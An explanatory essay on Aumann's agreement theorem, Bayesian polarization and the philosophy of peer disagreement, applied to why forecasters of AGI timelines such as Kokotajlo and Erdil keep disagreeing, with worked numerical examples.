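In Aumann's model, a person's information sorts the ways the world might be, which game theorists call states, into groups called cells. Alice can tell which cell contains the true state, but she can't tell the states within a cell apart. Together, the cells form her information partition. If someone rolls a die and tells her only whether the number is odd or even, her partition is {1,3,5}, {2,4,6}. When the number is even, she gives a six a probability of 1/3, because it is one of three equally likely states in her cell.

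Now suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for the event is *p* and Bob's is *q*. Let *S* be the smallest set of states that they commonly know to contain the true one. *S* must consist of whole cells of each person's partition, because if a cell lay partly outside *S*, someone in that cell couldn't rule out the states outside. Alice's probability is *p* in every one of her cells in *S*, so the event's probability across *S*, which is an average of these, is also *p*. By the same reasoning with Bob's cells, it is *q*. Alice and Bob have a common prior, so the event has only one probability across *S*, and *p* must equal *q*.

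That is the entire proof. Aumann wrote that he published it "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

### Reaching agreement by talking

The theorem describes people whose opinions are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how conversation can make opinions common knowledge. In its example there are nine equally likely states. Alice knows only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and Bob knows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} does. They want to know whether the true state is in {3,4}. It is 1, so the answer is no, but neither can tell.

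Alice knows the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces 1/3. She would have announced the same in her cell {4,5,6} but 0 in {7,8,9}, so her announcement publicly rules out states 7, 8 and 9.

Bob knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The answer is yes in two of those four states, so he announces a probability of 1/2. He would have announced 0 in state 5 or 6, so everyone can now rule those out as well.

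Alice repeats 1/3, which lets Bob rule out state 4. If the state had been 4, she would at first have been unable to tell 4, 5 and 6 apart. Bob's announcement would then have eliminated 5 and 6, and she would now be certain that the answer was yes. Ruling out 4 leaves Bob with 1, 2 and 3, so he announces 1/3 too.

Knowing each other's opinions is not enough for the theorem to apply. Alice and Bob each knew the other's probability before either of them spoke. Bob's was 1/2 in all three states Alice thought possible, and Alice's was 1/3 in all four states Bob thought possible. They could still rationally disagree, because Bob couldn't be sure that Alice knew his probability. For all he knew, the state was 4, in which case she would have thought his probability might be 0.

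Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement when the partitions are finite and the prior is shared. But the agreed probability can differ from the one the two people would reach by pooling their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both will say 1/2 however many times they exchange estimates, although showing each other the coins would settle the question. Such cases are rare in the mathematical sense, but two forecasters with the same median may also have left useful evidence unshared. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed figure is approximately correct.

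### How much talk is enough

Perhaps real people simply run out of time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected as much when he began working on the problem. In 2005, however, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that approximate agreement takes surprisingly little conversation. If two people with a common prior take turns stating their current probabilities, they will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

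1/(δε²) messages.

The proof uses the square of a person's estimate, averaged over all the states and weighted by the prior. Whenever a message leaves the listener more than ε away from the speaker with probability at least δ, the listener's average square exceeds the speaker's by more than δε². Each further message like this adds at least as much again. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the average can't either, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

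Two Bayesians with a common prior need at most 64 messages to have a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points. Erdil and Kokotajlo are at least 30 points apart on whether a software-only singularity will happen within three years. Two Bayesians with a common prior would need at most 111 messages to have a 90% chance of being closer than that. The limit doesn't depend on how much each of them has read. They can even just say "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an onlooker would expect, and the number of messages grows only by a constant factor.

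The probability of success comes from the shared prior, so Aaronson proved only that both people should *expect* to agree. If their prior is badly wrong about the world, his result guarantees very little, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) accordingly describes the premise as a prior that is both common and correct.

The other qualification is that reaching agreement may take too much computation. Aaronson also designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal Bayesians. The computation doesn't grow with the amount they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about 260,000 in the one-hour example. He concedes that this is impractical. Limited computing power might therefore still excuse persistent disagreement, even though limited time to talk doesn't.

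### Whether forecasters meet the premises

Real disputants violate some premise, and this is clear even before they finish talking. Aaronson imagines Bob giving useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replying that she puts it at 90%. If they met the premises, Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, rather than a compromise like 15%. By the same logic, Kokotajlo should expect Erdil to answer his "more than 50%" with a figure that is just as high on average. Anyone who has followed the two of them would expect Erdil to stay well below it.

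Common knowledge of opinions sounds like an impossible demand, but forecasters have come fairly close to it. In Habryka's 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil could each see the others' curves for the same milestone, and could see that the others had seen theirs. (Where people are forecasting different milestones, as Ord and Kokotajlo were, the theorem doesn't apply at all.)

They don't have to be completely sure of each other, either. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out that a small doubt permits only a small disagreement. Suppose two forecasters each allow a 5% chance that something has gone wrong between them, such as a lie or a misunderstanding. Each forecast is then a weighted average, with 95% of the weight on the figure they would share if nothing had gone wrong. Neither can be more than 5 points from that figure, so they can be at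 most 10 points apart. To explain a 30-point gap this way, their doubts would have to add up to at least 30%, which is a lot for two people who turned out to agree on more than Patel expected.

Cutting short the chain of "she knows that he knows" weakens the theorem much more. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number *n*, two rational people could repeat the same conflicting probabilities for *n* − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. In 2023 they proved the stronger result that any finite series of announcements, however erratic, could begin a rational conversation, provided that nobody claims complete certainty and is then contradicted. In one of their examples, an expert keeps saying 3/4 while the listener answers 1/4, then 1/4 again, and then 3/4.

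Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, reached a similar conclusion about beliefs. He showed that when people have different priors but consider the same states possible, a model with a common prior can match their beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to any finite number of levels. Most people lose track after three or four. Even if an interviewer asked Kokotajlo and Erdil what each thinks the other thinks, several levels deep, their answers couldn't prove that they started from different priors.

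These results show that long standoffs are possible, but Aaronson's bound limits how likely they are. The bound holds for every common prior, including the specially constructed ones, so people who share a prior should expect long standoffs to be rare. A single pair of forecasters might be one of the rare cases, but that is harder to believe of a whole field, even allowing for its shared evidence.

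Exact Bayesian reasoning is the premise that people most plainly fail to meet. For example, researchers' forecasts changed with the form of AI Impacts' question. Cowen and Hanson think this failure excuses less disagreement than it seems to. They compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a chief executive who wants the truth. The executive treats what the staff say as data and corrects for their biases, often imperfectly, before the company makes a statement. Two companies run this way would not knowingly keep contradicting each other.

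Hanson gives a more formal version for people who can't do all the calculations but want to come as close as possible to the Bayesian answer. If they make a few simple calculations, they can agree to disagree about facts only if they would also agree to disagree about something that has the same value in every possible world, such as a distant digit of pi. Private information doesn't help anyone work out a digit of pi, so their disagreement would have to come from how they think, not only from differences in what they have seen.

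### The charge of self-flattery

The common prior is the premise Cowen and Hanson could not relax. People with different priors can disagree forever without updating incorrectly. Scholars dispute which differences in priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson asked the easier question of whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to everyone else.

Cowen and Hanson concluded that people mostly don't follow their own rules for reasoning. In one survey, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in the field. People readily criticize others for favoring themselves, for example when a manager picks himself to give an important sales presentation. Yet they trust their own reasoning more than other people's, with little evidence that it is better.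 Mood, framing and other accidents bias each person's first impression of a topic, and the bias persists because people trust their own judgment. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, meaning that people hide from themselves that they are breaking their own rules, not that they lie about their opinions.

A forecaster who answers that she is better informed is making another factual claim. In Cowen and Hanson's example, John and Mary both see a car speed away, and Mary has better eyesight. Both should give her impression more weight than his. If they can't agree about whose eyesight is better, the theorem rules out that disagreement too.

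Cowen and Hanson also estimated how many people could be free of this fault. If one academic in 10,000 were free of it, and each academic had a thousand long conversations, there should be about ten pairs in the world who no longer disagreed on topics where people are tempted to flatter themselves. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, except perhaps among cults and fans.

The paper argues by elimination from what it calls stylized facts, some of which it says may be wrong. It doesn't measure how much self-flattery moves anyone's forecast. Its argument also fits some disputes over timelines better than others. Erdil's doubt about Cotra's kind of model, for instance, doesn't look much like self-flattery, although he may have trusted the doubt more because it was his own.

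### Where a prior comes from

A natural defence of such disagreement is that people are entitled to different priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let everyone have personal preferences but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. He also used Aumann's theorem to argue against the common prior assumption it rests on. People who seem rational disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that makes this impossible will fail to explain much of the world.

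Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, replies that probabilities and preferences mean different things. Calling an event unlikely doesn't mean that one cares little about it, so the freedom to choose one's preferences doesn't extend to probabilities.

His main argument is about origins. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who put this down to their priors. Say that one gives an infinite universe 80% and the other 30%. Both priors came from somewhere, such as genes or upbringing. Hanson asks what the first astronomer should have believed before finding out which prior he would get. He calls this hypothetical earlier outlook a pre-prior, and he proposes a consistency condition, pre-rationality:

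q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here E is the event that the universe is infinite, p₁ and p₂ are the priors that the two astronomers received, and q₁ is the first astronomer's pre-prior. The condition means that his prior should equal his pre-prior updated on which priors everyone received.

Suppose that an accident of birth could have swapped the two priors. The astronomer should then give an infinite universe 80% if he learns that he received the first prior, and 30% if he learns that he received the other. But hardly anyone thinks that the size of the universe influences which baby gets which temperament, so learning which prior he received shouldn't change his probability, and the two figures should be the same. He can keep his 80% only if he believes that the process that produced his prior tracked the truth about the universe and the one that produced his colleague's did not.

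A forecaster who predicts early AGI because of an optimistic temperament is in the same position, since people are no more likely to be born optimistic in worlds where AGI is near. If the prediction instead comes from what the forecaster learned in years of work on AI, it rests on evidence, and Aumann's theorem applies again.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is pre-rationality. A woman may know that if she had grown up in a doomsday sect, she would have been sure the world was about to end. She can regard that other self as mistaken without thinking that such an upbringing would have made the prophecies more likely to come true. By Hanson's definition she is not pre-rational, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong. The argument still gives her reason to explain why her actual upbringing deserves more trust than the one in the sect, and many forecasters would struggle to justify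 their choice of reference class in the same way.

Aaronson feels this pressure too, and asks how much confidence an opinion deserves if different genes would have produced the opposite one. But he ends his paper by rejecting the common prior, even as an idealization. He argues that Sunday school lessons help form five-year-olds' priors over religions, rather than updating a shared one. No one can say what the shared prior would be, either. One proposal is to favour simple hypotheses, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the observations. But when several possibilities are about equally simple, their probabilities depend mostly on the choice of programming language. Forecasters couldn't use such a rule to decide whether to compare AI with electricity or with its own recent run of results in mathematics.

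Different priors do not justify every disagreement. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the common claim that "anything can happen" without the assumption of a common prior. In the standard models, people know each other's priors, so each knows exactly what the other would conclude from the same information.

### Which premise fails

Because Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree, at least one of the theorem's premises must be false of them. Different priors, limits on what anyone can calculate, or self-flattery would each be enough to produce the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show whether either man is biased. The theorem also doesn't cover how far each should defer to the other if they are equals, which is a question for philosophers.

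How two forecasters behave could reveal more about why they disagree than the gap between their forecasts does. If they differ only in their priors, and each understands the other's, each should be able to predict how the other will react to a new AI result. If they have different evidence, sharing it should bring their forecasts closer. If self-flattery is responsible, each should give their own judgment more weight than that of a stranger with the same track record.

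## Bayesian models: how the same result can preserve or widen a gap

Two people with different priors can interpret a new AI result correctly, and in the same way, and still disagree as much as before. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change.

Suppose Ruth gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and Carl gives 20%. A new AI model then does something that both consider twice as probable if AGI is that near as if it isn't. Ruth's odds double from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%. Carl's double from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%.

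Ruth's odds were 16 times Carl's before the result, and they are still 16 times his afterwards. Each person's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) moved by log 2, so the gap between their log-odds is the same. Further evidence won't change that gap as long as they keep accepting the same likelihood ratios.

The gap in percentage points eventually shrinks, because neither of them can go above 100%. But for Carl to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, he needs evidence with a combined ratio of 76. Six independent results like the first would give him only 64, so he would need a seventh.

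The gap in percentage points can also grow before it shrinks. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a software-only singularity 50% and Erdil gives it 10%, which is close to their real figures, and both see a result that is four times as probable if the singularity is coming than if it isn't. They move to 80% and 31%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 49. Someone who saw only the percentages might think they had disagreed about the result.

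### Why most results move people so little

A likelihood ratio of 2 is high for a typical AI result. Suppose a new model sets a record on a coding benchmark, and Ruth and Carl would both have given this a 90% chance if AGI is near and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 9/8, and Carl would need 37 independent results of this kind to reach 95%. A failure would have been stronger evidence, since it was twice as probable if AGI is far off. Even impressive progress is weak evidence for either camp's view if both camps expected it.

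Carl also can't simply multiply the ratios, because successive benchmark gains are not independent when much the same training produces a model's scores on many tests. Say the first record had a 60% chance if AGI is near and 30% if it isn't, a ratio of 2. Once it has happened, another record on a similar test might have a 95% chance if AGI is near and 90% if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.06. The combined ratio is then about 2.1, instead of the 4 he would get by giving both records a ratio of 2.

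Forecasters can disagree about this overlap without disagreeing about any single result. Two people who start at 20% see six records, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. One treats the records as independent and ends at 94%, while the other thinks all six reflect a single advance, counts it once, and ends at 33%.

### What shared likelihoods rule out

In each of these examples, both people move in the same direction. Belief polarization usually means that two people move in opposite directions and end up further apart. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) proves that this can't happen among Bayesians who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

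Their argument also works for a whole timeline. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI earlier than another, and after some result her whole distribution moves earlier while his moves later. Her probability for the earliest possible year can't have fallen, and her probability for the latest can't have risen. The result must therefore be at least as probable if AGI arrives in the earliest year as if it arrives in the latest. His shift requires the reverse. Both conditions can hold only if the result is equally probable in either case, and then neither forecaster's probabilities for those two years change. Repeating the argument year by year shows that their probabilities for the other years don't change either.

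Medians are less constrained. *Political Polarization* (Dixit and Weibull, 2007) gives examples in which shared evidence drives opinions apart because it does not point steadily in one direction. Something similar could happen to timelines. In a hypothetical case, two forecasters think AGI will take 5, 15 or 25 years. They learn that spending on AI chips can't keep growing for much more than five years, which suggests that AGI will arrive either during the current surge or after a long wait. This news is four times as probable if AGI takes 5 or 25 years as if it takes 15.

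| | 5 years | 15 years | 25 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster leaning early, before | 40% | 50% | 10% | 15 |
| Forecaster leaning early, after | 64% | 20% | 16% | 5 |
| Forecaster leaning late, before | 10% | 50% | 40% | 15 |
| Forecaster leaning late, after | 16% | 20% | 64% | 25 |

Their medians were identical and are now twenty years apart. Baliga and colleagues object that Dixit and Weibull's examples separate only the means or medians, not the full distributions. The same is true here, since the early-leaning forecaster has also raised her probability for 25 years. But people mostly report and compare median timelines, so a public gap could open this way even though both forecasters agree completely about the news.

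Baliga and colleagues' own explanation of polarization departs from Bayes' rule. In their model, people dislike not knowing the true probabilities, and they stick to the forecasting plan that looked best before they saw the evidence. If their starting beliefs are extreme enough, they can move apart even after a result that is equally probable whichever view is right. That would matter for AI, where many results are close to neutral, but the model treats forecasts as partly a hedge against being badly wrong.

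### A worked example of polarization

Full polarization becomes possible among ordinary Bayesians if they differ on some background belief. Jane and Hugh both start at 50% on whether AGI is near. They differ only on whether benchmarks track real ability: Jane is 90% sure that they do, and Hugh gives it 10%. Neither thinks that the answer depends on when AGI will arrive. A model then gets a very high score, and they agree on how probable this was in each case:

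| | Benchmarks track ability | Benchmarks don't track ability |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| AGI is not near | 0.4 | 0.6 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they could arise in the following way. A high score is a sign of real progress if benchmarks track ability. Otherwise, high scores come from companies training their models for the tests, which they may do more when real progress is slow.

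Each of them calculates how probable the score was if AGI is near by averaging across the top row, weighting the entries by their own trust in benchmarks. They do the same with the bottom row.

- Jane, if AGI is near: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- Jane, if it is not: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42
- Hugh, if AGI is near: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35
- Hugh, if it is not: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58

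Jane and Hugh both start from even odds on AGI, see the same score and update without making a mistake. Jane's likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.42, or 1.79, so she ends at about 64%. Hugh's is 0.35 ÷ 0.58, or 0.60, so he ends at about 38%.

The high score hardly changes Jane and Hugh's disagreement about benchmarks. Such a score is slightly more probable if benchmarks track ability, so Jane's credence that they do rises from 90% to 92% and Hugh's from 10% to 13%.

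If high scores keep coming, and each is independent of the others given the two facts in the table, Hugh eventually turns round:

| High scores in a row | Jane: AGI is near | Hugh: AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 38% |
| 3 | 85% | 27% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 66% |

An unbroken run of high scores is much more probable under the top left cell of the table than under any other, so a long enough run eventually outweighs Hugh's distrust of benchmarks. But real AI results overlap so much that ten of them may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones, and the gap is widest at about that number.

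### Which background beliefs can do this

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when such a split is possible, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. The paper examines the simplest networks linking a hypothesis, some data and at most one other factor. If the other factor can affect the data only through the hypothesis, people who agree on how the diagram works must move in the same direction. If it can affect the data directly, they may move in opposite directions. Jane and Hugh's beliefs about benchmarks fit the second case, because companies' training for the tests affects scores whether or not AGI is near.

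Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

To check that such cases aren't rare exceptions, they gave the diagrams random probabilities, running 20,000 trials for each of six set-ups. Between 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence. They also gave 417 people a made-up diagnosis problem, with a chart showing how common four diseases were and two contradictory test results. When one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare disease of the opposite type, a Bayesian would dismiss the second result and become more confident in the initial diagnosis. Among people who had been reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% did so, compared with 22% in a control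 group. Without the reminder, the most common reaction was to become less confident. Responses leaned the way the theory predicts, but many people did not follow it.

The main objection is that an inventive theorist can find background beliefs to excuse almost any reaction. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter who thinks that most experts disagree with her and that research is less reliable when the experts are wrong. She would then take contradictory studies as evidence that the experts are wrong and she is right. With the numbers they chose, her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. Jern and colleagues don't claim that anyone in the experiment reasoned this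 way, only that the data can't rule it out.

Background beliefs can also concern how two questions are connected. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that Bayesians can move apart on every question at once if they learn that the answers are linked without learning what the answers are. Suppose one person gives 62.5% to each of two claims, that AGI is near and that AI will soon transform the economy, while another gives each 37.5%. They then learn that the claims are either both true or both false. With the priors in Danenberg's example, the optimist rises to 75% on each claim and the pessimist falls to 25%. An argument that shows how claims about AI are linked could therefore widen a disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

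The theory has testable limits. In this example, the pessimist's probability that *both* claims are true doubles, from 12.5% to 25%. Danenberg proves that Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods can't move apart on the separate claims and on all such combinations at once. If the pessimist became more confident that both claims were false and less confident that both were true, while the optimist did the reverse, a link between these two questions couldn't explain it, and they would have to differ on something else.

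### Disagreement that unlimited data can't end

Hugh came to agree because he knew exactly how probable a high score was in each of the four cases. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens when people are slightly unsure what the evidence means.

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability that AGI is near at 1/3 and another puts it at 2/3. Both will see an endless series of tests, each pointing to "near" or "not near". One expects the tests to be right 74% of the time and the other expects 76%, each with a very small margin. Both also allow a tiny chance that the tests are worthless. If 74% of the tests point to "near", the forecaster who expected 74% becomes almost certain that AGI is near. The other concludes that the tests don't work and returns to her prior. Whatever the percentage turns out to be, they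 end up at least about a third apart. Before seeing the tests, each was almost sure that she would learn the truth and the other would not.

People begin to doubt an instrument when its readings are too extreme, so rejecting a whole body of evidence because it came out at 74% instead of 76% may be less perverse than it seems. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that nuclear residue at three sites would strongly suggest a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a faulty detector. A forecaster might likewise see near-perfect scores on every benchmark and suspect that the benchmarks are flawed, especially if the models still performed poorly at work.

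Two of their other results limit how much this can explain. First, disagreement survives if the probabilities people give to increasingly surprising frequencies fall off slowly, but vanishes if they fall off as fast as in a bell curve. Second, when the two people have very little doubt about the evidence, they nearly agree for a long time before their views separate. AGI forecasters have only a few years of results, so tiny doubts can't account for the present gap. They would need substantial doubts about what the results mean, which many of them do have.

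Even in this model, people come to agree about how often future tests will give each result. Two forecasters could make the same predictions about next year's benchmark scores and keep disagreeing about AGI.

### Checking unwelcome evidence harder

People have to decide how carefully to examine evidence, which the discussion so far has left out. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, traces polarization to this decision. He contrasts two reactions to a study that contradicts one's view. In one, a dogmatist reasons that since the view is true, the study must be misleading, and ignores it. Kelly considers this plainly unreasonable, because someone who reasoned this way and consulted two equally reliable authorities who disagree would believe whichever spoke first.

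Participants in polarization experiments mostly examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, so they find more flaws in it. A person who doubts short timelines may check whether the questions in an impressive benchmark had leaked into the training data. A person who expects AGI soon may check whether a disappointing study used an old model or a poor prompt. Both may find real faults, and it would be odd to ask them to forget these. Kelly's explanation is therefore more charitable than the charge of dogmatism.

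Suppose a welcome study and an unwelcome one each have a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and that careful reading always reveals it. A reader who examines only the unwelcome study will reject it half the time and never reject the welcome one. Unless she remembers that the welcome study is just as likely to be flawed, her beliefs will drift towards what she already thought. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) discusses Kelly's defence of such selective scrutiny, which it describes as a claim that the practice is practically rational.

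This drift is also predictable, which it could not be for a standard Bayesian. If she expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her probability to 60% on average, she should be at 60% today. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) uses it to argue against most of the rational explanations of polarization, including Jern and colleagues'. These explanations can show why Jane and Hugh moved apart after a high score, but not how either of them could have foreseen the direction of their own shift. People often can foresee it. For example, a graduate may be fairly sure that two years at an AI company will shorten her timeline.

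Dorst's explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves even a careful person unsure how confident she ought to be. Searching a study for flaws can produce such evidence. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a reader would find an existing flaw 60% of the time. She then has a 30% chance of finding one and becoming certain. If she finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to 29%, which keeps the average across the two outcomes at 50%. But she can't tell how well she searched, so she might reasonably lower it only to 40%, which raises the average to 58%. She can therefore predict that searching will, on average, make her more suspicious of the study, even though the search gives her useful information.

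Critics can reply that a reader who can calculate this average can also correct for it, and that she is biased if she doesn't. Dorst has to maintain that she may be rational even though she can't tell, on a given occasion, how far she should have lowered her estimate.

*Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* makes a related argument about groups. Suppose a man is undecided on abortion and on guns and sees no connection between them, so he gives a 50% chance that the two questions have the same answer. If he can foresee that he will come to hold one side's views on both, he can also foresee that he will become more confident of a connection. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Polarization is Not Standard Bayesian*, objects that the man already knows other people's opinions on the two questions are correlated, so perhaps he should never have treated the questions as unrelated.

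### Telling a rational split from a biased one

These models show only that two forecasters could move apart rationally. Whether Kokotajlo, Erdil or anyone else has done so depends on what they believed beforehand and how they used those beliefs. An outsider can usually find, afterwards, prior beliefs that would make the divergence rational, so the useful observations are ones that could have contradicted that explanation.

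One is what a forecaster would conclude from the opposite result. By the martingale property, if a high score would raise Jane's probability, a low score must reduce it. With the numbers above, hers would fall from 50% to 30%. Hugh's would have to rise from 50% to 61%, because he thinks a low score suggests that companies aren't covering up slow progress by training for the tests. Few sceptics would say that a bad benchmark result makes it more likely that AGI is near. A sceptic who dismisses high scores as hype and takes low ones as proof that AI has stalled can't use Hugh's defence. Jern and colleagues compare reasoning of this kind to a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. An enthusiast who counts every success as progress and blames every failure on poor prompting has the same problem.

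It is best to ask forecasters about a benchmark before the result arrives, since they can change their opinion of it once they know the score. Researchers could also ask forecasters what they expect their own timelines to be in a year. Anyone who expects a shorter timeline on average, after allowing for the year that will have passed, already has a reason to shorten their current one.

Settling a background question is also informative. If Jane and Hugh learned after the first high score that benchmarks track ability, both should move to 67%, and if they learned the opposite, both should move to 33%. If Hugh accepts that benchmarks track ability but stays at 38%, something other than distrust of benchmarks was keeping him there.

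## Philosophy: what to believe when able people disagree

Jane and Hugh both updated correctly on a benchmark score, but neither considered the other's opinion. Philosophers have long argued about what a person should do on learning that someone equally able has studied the same evidence and reached a different answer. Aumann's theorem settles this only for perfect reasoners who share a prior. Real people make mistakes, so they have to decide how much to change their view when they may be the one who is wrong.

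### The restaurant bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes five friends who agree to add a 20% tip and split a restaurant bill evenly. One man works out in his head that each owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired or drunk, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks the man should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

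The friend is his epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as reliable on the question as he is. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a more exact test: before doing the sum, the man would have said that he and his friend were equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. On Elga's equal weight view, he should still think so after they disagree, and should give his own answer no extra weight, even if it is correct.

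Elga argues for this with an example of two friends who judge a long series of close horse races. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70. She would then conclude that she was the better judge without having learned the result of a single race, which Elga finds absurd.

Giving equal weight doesn't always mean meeting halfway. Suppose a woman is 92% sure of something, after allowing for her own possible mistakes, and then learns that a peer independently reached 91%. Christensen argues in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that she should become more than 92% sure, because the peer's answer makes it less likely that she slipped. The man at the restaurant also doesn't have to take his friend's answer seriously if she says $450, which is more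 than the whole bill, because he has checked his answer against the total and she evidently hasn't.

### Independence

The man can't use his own answer of $43 as a reason to dismiss his friend's answer of $45. Under the rule Christensen calls Independence, people should not rely on their own reasoning about a question when judging how far to trust someone else's opinion on it.

Without this rule, people could dismiss any amount of disagreement. The man could stick to $43 even if 17 expert calculators all got $45, and a beginner could likewise reject a whole field's consensus.

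Independence still allows confidence that rests on other grounds. Suppose the man did the sum on paper, checked it repeatedly with a calculator, and heard his friend say that she had done the same and got $45. Two people who check that carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd has happened. He knows that he isn't joking or confused, but he can't be as sure about her. He could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so the reasoning doesn't depend on his sum.

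A forecaster who discounts Erdil's opinion on the grounds that AI will automate research sooner than Erdil expects is relying on the disputed conclusion. A sceptic who treats a forecast of 2027 as proof of bad judgment is doing the same. Either could fairly point to the other's poor forecasting record or to evidence the other hasn't seen. But neither can be nearly certain of being right, as someone who has checked a sum on a calculator can.

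### When one person has reasoned better

Steadfast views allow people to keep most or all of their confidence when a peer disagrees. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, for example, keeps political and philosophical beliefs that equally able people reject, and supposes that he must have some insight he can't communicate. Christensen replies that the disagreement alone can't show which side has the insight.

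Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* takes a position between these, which he calls the total evidence view. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20% for some claim. One person gives it 20%, while a peer misjudges the evidence and gives it 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and Kelly objects that this calculation ignores the evidence itself. He thinks they should consider both the evidence and the two opinions, which here would leave them below 50%.

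He also imagines two peers who misread their evidence. It supports a probability of only 30%, but one gives 70% and the other 90%. They compromise on 80%, and the equal weight view seems to imply that this is reasonable, even though neither had a good reason for such a high figure.

Kelly thinks people should give some weight to their peers' opinions. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each tells her it is unsound. She should become less confident, because she might have made an error she can't see. If enough people judge independently, their opinions can outweigh nearly any argument.

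Christensen answers that responding properly to a peer is only one part of being rational. The two people who compromise on 80% have dealt correctly with their disagreement, but their belief is still unreasonable because they misread the original evidence.

The crux is whether someone who has reasoned well is better placed to know that than someone who has reasoned badly. Kelly thinks so, because a person who recognizes what the evidence supports has a justification that a person who misreads it lacks. An example in Christensen's earlier paper points the other way. A doctor works out a dose and then learns that someone had given her a drug that makes 99% of people bad at such calculations. Even if she is in the unaffected 1%, she should ask a colleague to check the dose.

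The two views have more similar implications for AGI timelines than for a mathematical proof. Kelly accepts that other people's opinions can count for more than the direct evidence when that evidence is thin, and nobody has anything like a proof of when AGI will arrive.

The equal weight view can also require its supporters to doubt it. If Elga regards Kelly, who rejects the view, as a peer on the subject of disagreement, he should become less confident in it. Elga (2010) accepts in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that a view requiring compromise with peers on every subject gives incoherent advice. He would exempt disagreements about how to respond to disagreement, so the view would still apply to disagreements about AI.

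### Whether evidence permits more than one answer

People who call the dispute over timelines a reasonable disagreement usually mean that neither side has made a mistake. If both sides have the same evidence, this is possible only if the evidence permits more than one rational opinion. Permissivism is the view that some evidence does. The philosopher Roger White argued against it in 2005 and defended the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to any claim.

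The philosophy blog post *Nothing on my mind* (2019) summarises one of White's arguments, which involves a pill that changes a person's belief. If the evidence permitted either belief, someone could take the pill to switch and be just as rational as before. But she would have noticed nothing new in the evidence, so the change would be capricious.

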